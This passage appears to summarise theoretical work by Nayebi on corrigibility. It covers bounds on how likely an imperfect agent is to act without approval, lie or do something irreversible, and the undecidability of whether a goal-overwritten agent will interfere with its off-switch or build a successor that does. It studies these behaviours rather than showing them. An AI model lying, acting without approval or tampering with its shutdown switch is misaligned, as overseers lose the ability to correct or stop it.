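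If the agent has learned its goals imperfectly or plans imperfectly, the theorem bounds the probability that it acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. The bound multiplies the errors by a factor that grows more than tenfold with each extra round and exceeds 11,000 after five rounds. If there are no errors, the bound is 0 for any number of rounds. The theorem's guarantee that people benefit on net also depends on their vigilance and on the caution condition, both taken from Carey and Everitt.

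Nayebi also considers an agent whose goals an attacker has overwritten. No algorithm can decide, for every such agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever interfere with its switch or build a successor that does. An efficient check is possible for a limited number of steps, so an inspector could certify the switch for a fixed period and would have to return before that period ended.
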